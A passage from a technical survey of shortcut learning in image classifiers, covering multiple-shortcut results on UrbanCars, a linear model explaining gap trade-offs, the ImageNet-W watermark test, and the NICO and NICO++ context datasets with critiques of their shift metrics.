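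A method can shrink the gaps by lowering accuracy everywhere, so they need to be read together with in-distribution accuracy. Each gap is also measured on only 250 test images, which gives a standard error of about 2 points at 85% accuracy, so a difference of less than about 6 points between two methods could be chance.

### Labels for one cue leave the other in place

A ResNet-50 trained with ERM reached an in-distribution accuracy of 97.6%. Its background gap was −15.3 points, its object gap was −11.2, and its combined gap was −69.2. When the background and the object both indicated the wrong label, the network classified only 28.4% of the cars correctly, far below the 50% it would get by guessing.

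Li and colleagues then tried four methods that use labels for the cues. Group DRO minimises the loss of the worst group, as on Waterbirds. Domain-independent training gives the network a separate output layer for each value of the cue. Subsampling cuts every group down to the size of the smallest. Last-layer retraining takes a network trained with ERM and refits only its final layer on balanced data. They gave each method labels for both cues, for the background only or for the second object only.

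| Labels for | Method | In-distribution accuracy | Background gap | Object gap | Combined gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cues | Group DRO | 91.6% | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
| Both cues | Domain-independent | 89.0% | −2.2 | −1.0 | +0.4 |
| Both cues | Subsampling | 71.1% | −4.7 | −0.3 | −6.3 |
| Both cues | Last-layer retraining | 89.7% | −10.7 | −6.9 | −45.2 |
| Background | Group DRO | 96.0% | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
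| Background | Domain-independent | 94.7% | +2.2 | −27.0 | −25.2 |
| Background | Subsampling | 92.6% | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| Background | Last-layer retraining | 97.4% | −9.8 | −13.6 | −58.9 |
| Object | Group DRO | 95.7% | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Object | Domain-independent | 94.2% | −36.1 | +2.8 | −35.8 |
| Object | Subsampling | 93.1% | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
| Object | Last-layer retraining | 97.4% | −19.1 | −8.6 | −64.9 |

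Using labels for both cues shrinks all three gaps but has drawbacks. They are greatest for subsampling, which discards all but 80 of the 8,000 training images because the smallest groups have only 10 images each.

Using labels for only one cue shrinks that cue's gap and widens the other cue's gap in all eight cases. Most of the increases are far too large to be sampling error. Subsampling illustrates why this happens. With only background labels, it keeps 200 images from each combination of car and background, so the background no longer predicts the class. The second object still matches the class 95% of the time, and the network learns to use it.

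Li and colleagues conclude that these methods amplify the unlabeled shortcut. But the combined gap also shrank in all eight cases, and the networks correctly classified more of the cars with two unusual cues than ERM did. Those cars should not have become easier to classify if a method had only swapped one shortcut for a stronger one.

### How a gap can grow without more reliance

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, explains both results with a small mathematical model. A linear classifier receives one feature that stands for the car and one for each cue. The strength of a feature depends on the probability $p$ that it agrees with the label in training:

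$$s = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Removing a shortcut means training on images in which that cue is random, which reduces its weight to zero. The classifier then adds up the evidence that remains. For an image whose car feature points to the right class, the answer is correct if the margin

$$M = s_{\text{car}} + \sum_{\text{usual cues}} s_j - \sum_{\text{unusual cues}} s_j$$

is greater than zero. The sums run only over cues that the training hasn't randomised.

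In UrbanCars, each cue has a strength of log 19, or 2.9. If the car's own appearance identifies its class 90% of the time, it has a strength of log 9, or 2.2. These strengths give the following margins.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Object randomised | Both cues randomised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cues usual | 8.1 | 5.1 | 2.2 |
| Unusual background | 2.2 | −0.7 | 2.2 |
| Unusual object | 2.2 | 5.1 | 2.2 |
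| Both cues unusual | −3.7 | −0.7 | 2.2 |

Under ordinary training, the model classifies a sedan on a forest road correctly because the stop sign beside it cancels out the forest. When training randomises the object, the stop sign no longer helps and the forest outweighs the car. The background gap therefore grows even though the model gives the background the same weight as before. In general, randomising a cue makes the model misclassify a group if the cue was helping that group and the group's margin was no larger than the cue's strength.

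The margin for images with two unusual cues rises at the same time, from −3.7 to −0.7. Alavi proves that randomising more cues never lowers worst-group accuracy in this model, even when it harms some other groups. Randomising either cue alone would be enough if the car's appearance indicated the correct label more than 95% of the time, because its strength would then exceed 2.9.

The model also predicts that if a method has removed the background cue completely, the object gap and the combined gap should be equal, because it no longer matters whether the background is usual or unusual. In the results of Li and colleagues, the two gaps are nearly equal for domain-independent training (−27.0 and −25.2) and for subsampling (−36.4 and −35.8), but not for group DRO (−26.9 and −56.5). Group DRO's small background gap of −4.2 is therefore misleading. The background still affects its answers a great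 deal, but the effect is visible only when the second object no longer supports the right answer.

Real networks aren't linear, so Alavi also ran experiments. One used small photographs of cats and dogs with four added cues: a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating. He randomised every possible subset of the four and measured accuracy on all 16 combinations of usual and unusual cues. Of the statistically significant changes, 97.6% went in the predicted direction. One prediction failed. Accuracy should have stayed the same for groups whose unusual cues were all randomised already, but it fell by 8.5 points on average. Alavi attributes this to images in which the animal was hard to recognise and the network had relied on the remaining cues to classify it correctly.

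The other experiment added a watermark to Waterbirds as a second cue. Randomising the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% for birds with only an unusual watermark. Randomising the watermark lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% for birds with only an unusual background. These losses were much smaller than the gains in worst-group accuracy, which rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with the background randomised, 85.8% with the watermark randomised, and 98.2% with both randomised.

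### Methods that have to find the shortcuts

Labels for backgrounds and nearby objects are rare in practice, so Li and colleagues also tested methods that train without them. They still used labels for all eight groups in the validation set to decide when to stop training. The table ranks these methods, along with ERM and their own Last Layer Ensemble, from smallest to largest combined gap.

| Method | In-distribution accuracy | Background gap | Object gap | Combined gap |
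|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7% | −2.1 | −2.7 | −5.9 |
| CF+F | 96.8% | −16.0 | +0.4 | −19.4 |
| Spectral decoupling | 97.3% | −15.0 | −3.6 | −36.1 |
| Just Train Twice, 1 epoch | 95.9% | −8.1 | −13.3 | −40.1 |
| EIIL, 1 epoch | 95.5% | −4.2 | −24.7 | −44.9 |
| EIIL, 2 epochs | 95.5% | −21.5 | −6.8 | −49.6 |
| Just Train Twice, 2 epochs | 94.6% | −23.3 | −5.3 | −52.1 |
| Mixup | 98.3% | −12.6 | −9.3 | −61.8 |
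| Learning from Failure | 97.2% | −11.6 | −18.4 | −63.2 |
| DebiAN | 98.0% | −14.9 | −10.5 | −69.0 |
| ERM | 97.6% | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| AugMix | 98.2% | −10.3 | −12.1 | −70.2 |
| Cutout | 97.8% | −15.8 | −10.4 | −71.4 |
| CutMix | 96.6% | −45.0 | −4.8 | −86.5 |

Mixup, CutMix, Cutout and AugMix are general-purpose ways of altering training images, and spectral decoupling penalises large output values. None of them uses knowledge of the shortcuts. CutMix, which pastes a patch of one image onto another and mixes their labels, tripled the background gap. It is also the clearest case of a network relying more on a shortcut, because accuracy fell from 28.4% to 10.1% on images where both the background and the second object were unusual for the label. If the network had only stopped using the second object as a cue, that accuracy should have risen.

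CF+F uses the car's outline to grey out the car in some training images and replace everything around it with noise in others. It closed the object gap but did not reduce the background gap. Li and colleagues count it among the methods that amplify a shortcut, because its background gap was −16.0 instead of −15.3, but a difference of 0.7 points is well within sampling error. They also count Cutout for its background gap and AugMix for its object gap, and those differences are well within sampling error too.

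Learning from Failure, Just Train Twice, EIIL and DebiAN try to identify the images that go against the shortcut. DebiAN trains a second network alongside the classifier to do this, and its gaps were almost the same as ERM's. The other three assume that a network learns shortcuts early, so they use its early mistakes to find the exceptions. With two shortcuts, the result depends on when those mistakes are collected. After one epoch (one pass through the training data), an ERM network's predictions matched the background in 82.6% of the balanced validation images, the second object in 60.6% and the car in only 55.2%. After two epochs, they matched the background and the second object in roughly 71% each.

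EIIL divides the training images according to the predictions of a briefly trained network, then applies group DRO. With a network trained for one epoch, it nearly closed the background gap but doubled the object gap. With one trained for two epochs, it narrowed the object gap but widened the background gap. Just Train Twice followed the same pattern, though its wider object gap after one epoch is within sampling error. Li and colleagues also gave Learning from Failure a second shortcut-detecting network, hoping that each would find a different shortcut, but it did no better than ERM.

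### Last Layer Ensemble

Li and colleagues designed Last Layer Ensemble for cases in which someone knows what kinds of shortcut exist but has no labels for them. It produces more of the rare combinations by editing training images:

1. For the background, it places a car and a second object from one class on a background from an image of the other class.
2. For the second object, it keeps a car and a background from one class and adds an object from the other.
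3. One shared network turns all the images into features, and three separate output layers learn from the original images, the images with a new background and the images with a new object.
4. A fourth output layer learns to recognise which of these three kinds of image it has received. At test time, its estimates decide how much each of the other layers counts.

The final scores are a weighted sum,

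$$z(x) = \sum_{d} P(d \mid x)\, z_d(x)$$

where $d$ is the kind of image and $z_d$ the output of the layer trained on that kind. Separate layers help because a single edit can make another shortcut worse. Changing the texture of a photograph, for example, can make a watermark stand out more.

On UrbanCars, this reduced all three gaps to less than 6 points while lowering in-distribution accuracy by less than one point. The model also correctly classified about 91% of images with two unusual cues, even though these make up only about 5% of the edited images. Most of the gain depended on training the shared network along with the output layers. When Li and colleagues froze the shared network, the combined gap was −43.3.

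The comparison with the other methods is somewhat uneven because Last Layer Ensemble needs outlines of the car and the second object, and it pastes image layers together in much the same way that UrbanCars was built. Its result shows that two known shortcuts can be removed together when each can be edited cleanly.

### UrbanCars rebuilt

Alavi regenerated UrbanCars with the released code and a slightly different version of MaskFormer. He trained every method with the same optimiser and number of steps. His own method, PEEL, tests a list of possible edits, such as swapping the background, and measures how much each one changes the network's output. It keeps the edits that change the output more than harmless ones do, such as a horizontal flip. It then checks a sample to make sure the car is unchanged and trains a new network on the edited images.

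| Method | In-distribution accuracy | Background gap | Object gap | Combined gap | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 98.5% | −8.3 | −10.1 | −61.4 | 20.0% |
| Just Train Twice | 92.2% | −1.2 | −16.4 | −16.5 | 71.2% |
| Group DRO, both cues | 95.0% | −6.8 | −4.3 | −10.7 | 80.5% |
| Last-layer retraining, both cues | 94.2% | −4.8 | −3.4 | −3.6 | 86.9% |
| PEEL | 97.3% | −0.5 | −2.1 | +0.5 | 94.1% |

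Just Train Twice again reduced the background gap and widened the object gap by 6 points. The object gap had a standard deviation of almost 5 points over three runs, so this result only weakly supports the original finding. ERM's background gap is 7 points smaller than in the original paper, a difference about as large as some of the effects discussed here.

Worst-group accuracy is still useful because the gaps average over the two classes, which can differ widely. ERM's combined gap corresponds to an average accuracy of 37.1%, but the worse class scored 20.0%, so the other must have scored about 54%.

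PEEL's high score depends on perfect edits, as does Last Layer Ensemble's. Alavi stored each image as separate layers, so he could swap the background without touching the car. A variant that used image-editing models to make the edits reached a worst-group accuracy of only 72.0%. Its edits rarely damaged the main object, but across the datasets he tested, only 14–43% of the accepted edits changed the background.

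### Following one cue through the layers

The gaps come from a network's final answers, while *Inference Dynamics* uses UrbanCars to examine where in the network a cue takes effect. For every image, the researchers made one copy with a background of the opposite type and another without the second object. They kept the pairs of original and edited images in which the edit clearly lowered the score of the class the network had first chosen.

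They then ran the original and the edited copy through the network side by side. At one layer at a time, they took the internal values at the cue's location from the edited copy and put them into the original. If $z$ is the original score, $z'$ the score of the edited copy and $z_l$ the score after the exchange at layer $l$, the share of the cue's effect that the exchange undoes is

$$W_l = \frac{z - z_l}{z - z'}$$

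This share is close to 1 in early layers and drops later because information about the cue has spread to other parts of the image, including the car. The researchers call a cue "locked in" once the share stays at or below 0.2 for three layers in a row. On UrbanCars, this happened in 86% of the pairs for ResNet-50 and 89% for a vision transformer, typically about two-thirds of the way through the network.

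Their correction method, Evidence Reset, replaces the values at the cue's location before that point. Averaged over the two architectures, its worst-group accuracy was 77.3%, compared with 72.1% for Last Layer Ensemble and 47.7% for ERM. Evidence Reset requires the cue's location in every test image, which Last Layer Ensemble does not. These scores can't show whether correcting one cue widened the gap for the other.

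Alavi retrained only the final layer of an ERM network on images with swapped backgrounds and objects, and worst-group accuracy rose from 20.0% to 89.1%. The information needed to recognise the car was therefore still available at the end of the network, although the original final layer had used it poorly. "Locked in" is too strong a term if it suggests that nothing can be done later.

### ImageNet-W: a watermark on pictures of cartons

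Both shortcuts in UrbanCars are deliberate, but Li and colleagues also found an accidental one in ImageNet. Many training pictures of the class "carton" have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, naming a carton factory or contact person. None of the carton pictures in the validation set has this watermark. A standard ResNet-50 recognised only 48% of the validation cartons, compared with 76% accuracy over all 1,000 classes.

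To test whether the watermark was responsible, ImageNet-W adds a translucent line of Chinese characters, the word for "shortcut" repeated three times, to every validation image. ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, but its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points because it had learned to associate the watermark with cartons.

The rise on cartons is better evidence of a shortcut than the overall fall. Across all images, the average probability that ResNet-50 gave to "carton" rose from 0.07% to about 7.6%, too small an increase to explain most of the 27-point loss in accuracy. The characters may also lower accuracy by hiding part of the object or resembling other things. A line of simpler Chinese characters lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by only 6 points, and a line of English letters lowered it by 5.5. Li and colleagues chose the text with the largest effect, so 49.4% is close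 to a worst case.

Larger models did better, but every model was affected. Accuracy fell by an average of 10.7 points. Versions of CLIP lost at most 4–5 points, and their accuracy on cartons rose by 12–16 points. The web images used to train some of these versions also include cartons with watermarks. But ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so a rise of 12 points means six more correct answers.

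ImageNet-W shows that a shortcut can arise from ordinary data collection and survive in widely used networks. It provides much weaker evidence about whether fixing one shortcut strengthens another. Li and colleagues combined it with tests for texture and with the background gap from ImageNet-9. Training on pictures with altered textures raised the carton effect from 30 to 36 points, a difference of three images. Most changes in the background gap were under half a point. One exception was SWAG, a network pretrained on 3.6 billion Instagram images. With only a new final layer, it did much better than an ordinary network on drawings and other unusual renditions, but its background gap was 10.4 points, compared with 5.4 for the ordinary network. Retraining the whole network reduced SWAG's gap to 4.4 points.

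Last Layer Ensemble, which has separate output layers for altered textures, backgrounds and watermarks, did better than ERM in all of these tests. The watermark reduced ResNet-50's accuracy by 6.2 points, compared with 25.4 under ERM, and accuracy on ordinary images stayed within 0.2 points of ERM's.

### Watermarks that move around

The second object in UrbanCars always has the same size and position, so it may be easier for a network to exploit than a cue in a real photograph. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) raise this objection in *MiMu* and use watermarks that vary in font, size and position. They added class-specific watermarks to the ImageNet-9 training images and trained ViT-Large, a vision transformer. In a preliminary experiment, the network relied more on backgrounds than on watermarks. When the training images contained both cues, its accuracy on the altered test images was between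 the results for each cue alone.

Their method trains two copies of the network. The first gets an extra penalty for confident mistakes. The second learns from the first one's outputs while training hides a random tenth of the image patches from its attention, so that it can't rely on one region.

| Training method | Ordinary test images | Random backgrounds | Random watermarks | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
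| ERM | 98.0% | 77.1% | 73.6% | 74.2% |
| Just Train Twice | 98.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| EIIL | 98.1% | 76.8% | 73.0% | 74.3% |
| CutMix | 97.5% | 76.8% | 73.1% | 73.7% |
| MiMu | 97.8% | 80.2% | 80.4% | 78.7% |

These results differ considerably from those on UrbanCars. Changing both cues instead of only the watermark lowers accuracy by less than 2 points for MiMu and not at all for the other methods, so the two cues don't combine to cause a loss close to 69 points. EIIL and CutMix, which had large side effects on UrbanCars, change every score by less than one point. MiMu improves accuracy on all three altered test sets by 3–7 points, without increasing reliance on one cue while reducing reliance on the other.

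Zhao and colleagues changed several things at once, including the size of the network, its pretraining and the kind of cue, so their experiment can't identify the cause of the difference. But it casts doubt on whether the large trade-offs on UrbanCars are typical of photographs. The trade-offs are probably larger on UrbanCars because it has a fixed layout, two equally strong cues, and only ten training images per class in which both cues are unusual.

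## NICO and NICO++: web photographs sorted by object and context

Waterbirds and UrbanCars give researchers full control over the background because every image is a composite. He, Shen and Cui (2019), in *Towards Non-I.I.D. Image Classification*, wanted to keep some of that control while using ordinary photographs. They labeled each photograph in their dataset, NICO, with an object and a context, such as "dog" and "on snow", so researchers can choose which contexts go into training and which into the test. NICO stands for "Non-I.I.D. Image dataset with Contexts". Images are I.I.D. (independent and identically distributed) when the training and test sets are random draws from the same distribution, and NICO lets researchers break that assumption on purpose.

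### Searching for an object in a context

He and colleagues built the dataset in four steps:

1. They picked ten animals and nine vehicles from the object classes of MSCOCO, a collection of everyday photographs with labelled objects. They preferred classes that look clearly different from each other.
2. For each class, they looked up which tags often accompany it in YFCC100M, a large collection of tagged photographs from Flickr. They dropped tags that go with only a few classes and screened the rest by hand.
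3. They joined each class to each of its contexts, sent the resulting phrases to Google and Bing image search, and collected the top results.
4. They kept the images that really showed both the object and the context, and tried to keep the contexts of a class similar in size.

NICO has 19 classes, 188 contexts (counting each class's contexts separately) and nearly 25,000 images. The dog class has 1,624 images, ranging from 87 in the street to 280 on the beach. Some combinations are scarce, such as rats on snow and cats in water, which have only 50 images each. MetaCoCo, which uses the same kind of photographs, tests how well a classifier learns new classes from a few examples.

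About a third of the animal contexts in NICO describe the animal itself rather than the background, such as "eating", "lying" or "white". If a classifier is trained on standing dogs and tested on lying ones, the dog's outline changes. A white bear is often a polar bear, which is a different species from a brown bear. Two of the boat contexts, "sailboat" and "yacht", are kinds of boat. A classifier can fail on any of these contexts without having used a background shortcut.

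The contexts also overlap. Cats have separate contexts for "in river" and "in water". A dog labelled "running" may well be on grass, so leaving out the context "on grass" doesn't remove all the grass from the training images. He and colleagues list more independent contexts among their plans for improving the dataset.

### Four ways to split the dogs

NICO has no single official test. He and colleagues describe four settings, which differ in how they divide the contexts between training and test:

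- **Minimum bias** ignores the contexts. A random split puts dogs on snow, dogs on the beach and all the others into training and test in about the same proportions.
- **Proportional bias** uses every context in both sets but changes the shares. The training set might have five dogs on the beach for every dog in each other context, while the test set has equal numbers.
- **Compositional bias** leaves some contexts out of training. A classifier might learn from dogs in seven contexts and then meet dogs on snow, in water and in cages for the first time.
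- **Adversarial bias** also puts the missing contexts behind other animals. If the training set has cats and horses on snow but no dogs on snow, snow becomes evidence against "dog", and the test then shows dogs on snow.

A NICO score means little unless we know how the contexts were split between training and testing. Ye and colleagues classified NICO as a correlation-shift dataset, but a split that tests on contexts unseen in training has a different kind of shift. Later papers have added their own variants. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2022), for example, trains on seven unevenly sized contexts per animal and tests on all ten.

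### The Non-I.I.D. Index

To measure how far a class's test images differ from its training images, He and colleagues defined the Non-I.I.D. Index. A trained network turns each image into a list of $d$ numbers, called features. For class $C$, the index is

$$\text{NI}(C) = \left\lVert \frac{\bar{z}_{\text{train}} - \bar{z}_{\text{test}}}{\sigma} \right\rVert_2$$

where $\bar{z}_{\text{train}}$ and $\bar{z}_{\text{test}}$ are the average features of the training and test images, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of each feature over both sets together. The division is feature by feature, and the double bars take the square root of the sum of squares.

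They first tried the index on ImageNet. They chose ten kinds of animal, drew one subclass for each (such as Labrador for dog), trained a small network and computed the index for every class. They did this three times with different subclasses. The index had a correlation of 0.95 with test error. It was above zero for every class, which they took as evidence that ImageNet's training and test images come from different distributions.

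That last inference doesn't hold, because two random samples never have exactly the same average. If both sets come from one distribution, the difference between their averages on a single feature has a variance of $\sigma^2(1/n_{\text{train}} + 1/n_{\text{test}})$. Dividing by $\sigma^2$ and adding up $d$ features gives the value that sampling alone should produce:

$$\text{NI} \approx \sqrt{d\left(\frac{1}{n_{\text{train}}} + \frac{1}{n_{\text{test}}}\right)}$$

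The random split of NICO's animals has 8,000 training and 2,000 test images, or about 800 and 200 per class. The last layer before the network's output has 50 units, so $d$ is probably 50. With that value, the formula gives 0.56 for animals and 0.53 for vehicles, but the reported averages are 3.85 and 3.20. Even with the 512 features of the preceding layer, the expected value for animals would be only 1.8.

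He and colleagues attribute the high values to the variety of the photographs, which are less tidy than ImageNet's. But variety affects both halves of a random split equally. A more likely cause is that they trained the network on the same images they then compared with the test images. A network that has memorised its training images gives nearly the same features to all the dogs in them, but different features to many of the dogs in the test images.

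A small effect of this kind is enough. Suppose that each of the 50 features equals 1 for every training image of a class, and that for a share $e$ of the test images it flips to −1. With four training images for every test image, the index is

$$\text{NI} = \sqrt{\frac{50\,e}{0.2\,(1 - 0.2\,e)}}$$

which reaches 3.85 when $e$ is only 6%. The network misclassified half of the animal test images, so flips on that scale are easy to believe.

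The same mechanism could explain much of the correlation with test error. If the network generalises badly on one class, that class will have both a high error and a large difference between training and test features, even with no distribution shift. Features from a network trained on other images would avoid the problem.

The index is still usable for comparisons if the random split serves as the zero point.

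| Split | Animals | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 3.85 | 3.20 |
| Proportional bias | 4.17–4.53 | – |
| Compositional bias | – | 4.13–4.34 |
| Unseen contexts, one training context dominant | – | 4.44–4.90 |

The index rises as the settings get harsher, so it does respond to changes of context. But even when nothing has changed, it is already more than half as large as in the harsher settings.

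### CNBB and the first results

He and colleagues also proposed a training method, ConvNet with Batch Balancing (CNBB), that needs no context labels. It tries to break up features that occur together, because a classifier can't tell which of two such features matters. If floppy ears and grass nearly always appear together, the method gives more weight to images that have only one of them. For each batch of training images, it works as follows:

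1. The network computes the features $z_i$ of each image $i$. An extra term in the loss pushes every feature towards −1 or 1, so that each one is roughly "off" or "on".
2. The method takes each feature $j$ in turn and divides the batch into images with that feature on ($I_{ij} = 1$) and off ($I_{ij} = 0$).
3. It looks for image weights $w_i$ that make the other features, $z_{i,-j}$, equal on average in the two halves:

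$$\min_{w}\ \sum_{j=1}^{d}\left\lVert \frac{\sum_i w_i I_{ij}\, z_{i,-j}}{\sum_i w_i I_{ij}} - \frac{\sum_i w_i (1-I_{ij})\, z_{i,-j}}{\sum_i w_i (1-I_{ij})}\right\rVert_2^2 + \alpha\lVert w\rVert_2^2$$

4. The network then takes a training step with these weights on the images' losses.

The weights can't be negative and add up to 1. The term with $\alpha$ keeps them from concentrating on a few images.

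In the hardest experiment, He and colleagues trained on seven contexts of each vehicle and tested on the other three. They gradually increased one training context from the same size as each of the others (1:1) to five times as large (5:1).

The table gives the accuracy on the unseen contexts.

| Dominant context to each other context | Plain network | With batch normalisation | CNBB |
|---|---|---|---|
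| 1:1 | 37.07% | 33.87% | 38.98% |
| 2:1 | 35.20% | 32.93% | 36.89% |
| 3:1 | 34.53% | 31.20% | 35.87% |
| 4:1 | 34.13% | 30.93% | 35.33% |
| 5:1 | 33.73% | 30.67% | 35.02% |

The plain network loses 3.3 points as one context comes to dominate. CNBB loses 4.0 points, so its lead over the plain network shrinks from 1.9 to 1.3 points. This counts against the paper's conclusion, based on averages over whole experiments, that CNBB helps more when the shift is larger.

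These differences are also small for the size of the test. Every score of the plain network is a multiple of 1/750, so the test set probably has 750 images. Each score then has a standard error of about 1.7 points, and the plain network's decline amounts to 25 images. That decline is probably real because it is steady over five ratios, but CNBB's lead is much less certain. CNBB also had an advantage in tuning, since He and colleagues tried nine values of $\alpha$, describe no separate validation set, and plot how $\alpha$ affects test accuracy.

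These scores are all low because the network starts from random parameters and is small, with five convolutional layers and an input of 64 × 64 pixels. Even on the random split, where contexts don't change, it classifies only 49.6% of animals correctly, and CNBB 49.9%. The decline of 3.3 points is small compared with this error rate of about 50%, so a change of context doesn't cause most of the errors.

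For vehicles, the plain network scored 63.0% on the random split, 26 points more than with unseen contexts. Some of this gap may be due to training set size, which probably differed too. At a ratio of 5:1 with seven contexts, the dominant context supplies 5 of every 11 images. No vehicle context has more than 281 images, so a class could have at most about 620 training images, and usually far fewer. The random split had almost 890 per class on average. He and colleagues kept the training size the same at every ratio, so the 1:1 result has the same disadvantage.

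The NICO paper reports no accuracy for adversarial bias, only a rising index. This is the only setting designed to make a context suggest the wrong class, so the experiments don't show how much a reversed correlation would reduce accuracy.

### NICO++: the same contexts for every class

In NICO, each class has its own list of contexts, so a researcher can't withhold one context from all classes at once. *NICO++* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2022) introduced a much larger successor that fixed this.

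| | NICO | NICO++ |
|---|---|---|
| Classes | 19 | 80 |
| Images | about 25,000 | about 232,400 |
| Contexts shared by all classes | 0 | 10 |
| Further contexts for each class | 9 or 10 | 10 |

The shared contexts are water, grass, sand, rock, autumn, winter, indoor, outdoor, dim and dark. Each covers a range of situations, so "water" includes swimming, pools and rivers. The class-specific contexts are as mixed as in NICO. Those for dogs include "running", "wearing clothes" and the breed "pug dog".

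To build NICO++, Zhang and colleagues again used search phrases such as "dog sitting on grass", this time more than 32,000 of them. They downloaded over a million images and kept less than a quarter, those for which two annotators agreed on both the object and the context. The public release has 60 of the classes and six of the shared contexts.

NICO++ is larger, but it still has few pictures of some objects in some contexts. By the published counts, it has 313 pictures of computer monitors indoors but exactly 50 in each of seven other shared contexts. It has 4,620 pictures of dogs across the ten shared contexts, but 661 of cauliflowers.

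### Two measures of shift

Zhang and colleagues replaced the Non-I.I.D. Index with two measures. Covariate shift is a change in the images, and concept shift is a change in the rule that connects images to labels. For the first, they take two classifiers $h_1$ and $h_2$ and compare how much they disagree on training and on test images. The measure is the largest difference that any pair can produce:

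$$M_{\text{cov}} = \sup_{h_1,h_2} \big|\, L_{\text{train}}(h_1,h_2) - L_{\text{test}}(h_1,h_2) \,\big|$$

Here $L(h_1,h_2)$ is the average disagreement between classifiers $h_1$ and $h_2$. If any function is allowed as a classifier and disagreement counts as 0 or 1, the metric equals half the total absolute difference between the two probability densities, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

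For concept shift, they compare the correct labelling rule of the training data, $f_{\text{train}}$, with that of the test data, $f_{\text{test}}$. $M_{\text{cpt}}$ is the disagreement between the two rules, measured on either the training or the test images, whichever gives the larger value. From these definitions they prove a lower limit on the test error $\varepsilon_{\text{test}}$ of any classifier with training error $\varepsilon_{\text{train}}$:

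$$\varepsilon_{\text{test}} \ \ge\ M_{\text{cpt}} - M_{\text{cov}} - \varepsilon_{\text{train}}$$

According to the NICO++ paper, a good benchmark should have a large covariate shift, which makes it hard, and a small concept shift, which keeps it solvable. Under concept shift, labels mean different things in the training and test sets, so a classifier that fits the training set well must fail on part of the test set.

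| Dataset | Covariate shift | Concept shift |
|---|---|---|
| NICO++ | 0.338 | 0.192 |
| NICO | 0.276 | 0.298 |
| PACS (photographs, paintings, cartoons, sketches) | 0.325 | 0.537 |
| DomainNet (six styles of picture) | 0.302 | 0.612 |

NICO++ has the best value in both columns, although its lead over PACS in covariate shift is well within the margin of error. The concept shift column has a more serious problem, because it can count a network's failure to generalise as a change in what a label means. Nobody knows the correct labelling rules as formulas, so Zhang and colleagues replaced them with two networks, one trained on each set, and counted how often each failed on the other's images. A network trained on photographs may fail to recognise a sketch of a dog, for example, even though the label "dog" means the same thing in both sets.

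The numbers for PACS confirm this. With a concept shift of 0.537 and a covariate shift of 0.325, a classifier that fits the training data should have a test error rate of at least 21%. Lyou, Choi and colleagues (2026) report an error rate of 3.1% on PACS with a ResNet-50 in *Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck*. They use a slightly different split, training on three styles and testing on the fourth, but the gap is far too wide to be explained by the split. The low value for NICO++ may simply mean that networks handle a new context better than a new style of drawing.

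### Results on unseen contexts

In the standard test on NICO++, a classifier is trained on four of the six public contexts and tested on the other two. Three such splits cover all six. Zhang and colleagues also designed two flexible tests that use both shared and class-specific contexts and give each class its own selection. In the "random" version, a context that is common for one class in training can appear behind another class in the test, so relying on it leads to errors. The "compositional" version prevents this by using the dominant contexts only in training.

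Their networks are ResNet-50s pretrained on ImageNet. The oracle is the same network trained on other images from the test contexts.

| Test | ERM | Best method | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 77.1% | 78.9% (EoA) | 89.0% |
| Flexible, random | 74.2% | 77.4% (StableNet) | 84.6% |
| Flexible, compositional | 78.0% | 79.6% (EoA) | 86.2% |

EoA averages a network's parameters during training and combines several of these averaged networks. StableNet, much like CNBB, weights images to make features independent. It gains most where contexts can mislead, which fits its purpose, but a different method came first in the random test with the smaller ResNet-18. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by up to 28 points on Waterbirds but improves on ERM by only 0.2 points in the standard test.

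The test sets are large enough that differences of a point or two are meaningful. Each split has roughly 20,000 to 35,000 test images, so sampling error is about 0.3 points or less. ERM's accuracy varies much more between contexts, from 71% for water to 82% for grass.

The distance to the oracle is harder to interpret because the oracle is itself a trained network, and better training can raise its accuracy. In two other splits, the oracle's accuracy rose from 85.6% to 89.1% and from 86.3% to 88.7% between the 2022 version of the paper and the final one, while ERM's scores stayed the same.

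### The NICO Challenge

A context left out of the training set may not be new to a pretrained network. ImageNet has plenty of animals on rocks and vehicles in autumn, so the network has probably already learned from such scenes. Zhang and colleagues repeated their experiments on two of their splits with randomly initialised networks. ERM's accuracy dropped from 77.5% to 54.0% on one split and from 79.2% to 55.6% on the other, and the best method beat ERM by only 1–2 points.

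For a public competition in 2022, the organisers therefore banned pretrained parameters. They retrained the top ten teams' models themselves to check that every team had started from random parameters (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2022, *NICO Challenge*). One track used only the shared contexts, and the other also included contexts that were not shared. The final ranking relied on private test images.

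*Bag of Tricks for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes the winning entry for domain generalisation. The entry combined several training objectives, data augmentation, and other training and testing techniques, none of them specific to backgrounds. It scored 88.2% on the public test set and 75.7% on the private one. Tuning on the public set and harder private images could each explain some of the 12.5-point gap, but the two scores alone aren't enough to separate their effects.

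### NICO++ in 2026

Researchers still use NICO++, often alongside Waterbirds. Feng, Liao and Lin (2026), in *Rank2Replace*, trained small classifiers on features from a frozen network that divides each image into seven regions. In their own method, a vision-language model ranks the regions by how much they help with the task. Training then replaces the features of all but the top region with features from another image, so that the replaced features no longer predict the label. The table gives accuracy on the worst of the four Waterbirds groups and on the worse of the two test contexts in each NICO++ split. IRM is invariant risk minimisation, a method for learning features that support the same classifier in every environment.

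| Method | Waterbirds | Autumn, rock | Dim, grass | Outdoor, water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, classes balanced | 37.1% | 63.3% | 59.8% | 53.2% |
| IRM | 60.5% | 62.3% | 58.2% | 51.9% |
| Group DRO | 54.0% | 62.0% | 59.3% | 53.1% |
| Rank2Replace | 63.1% | 72.1% | 68.6% | 64.3% |

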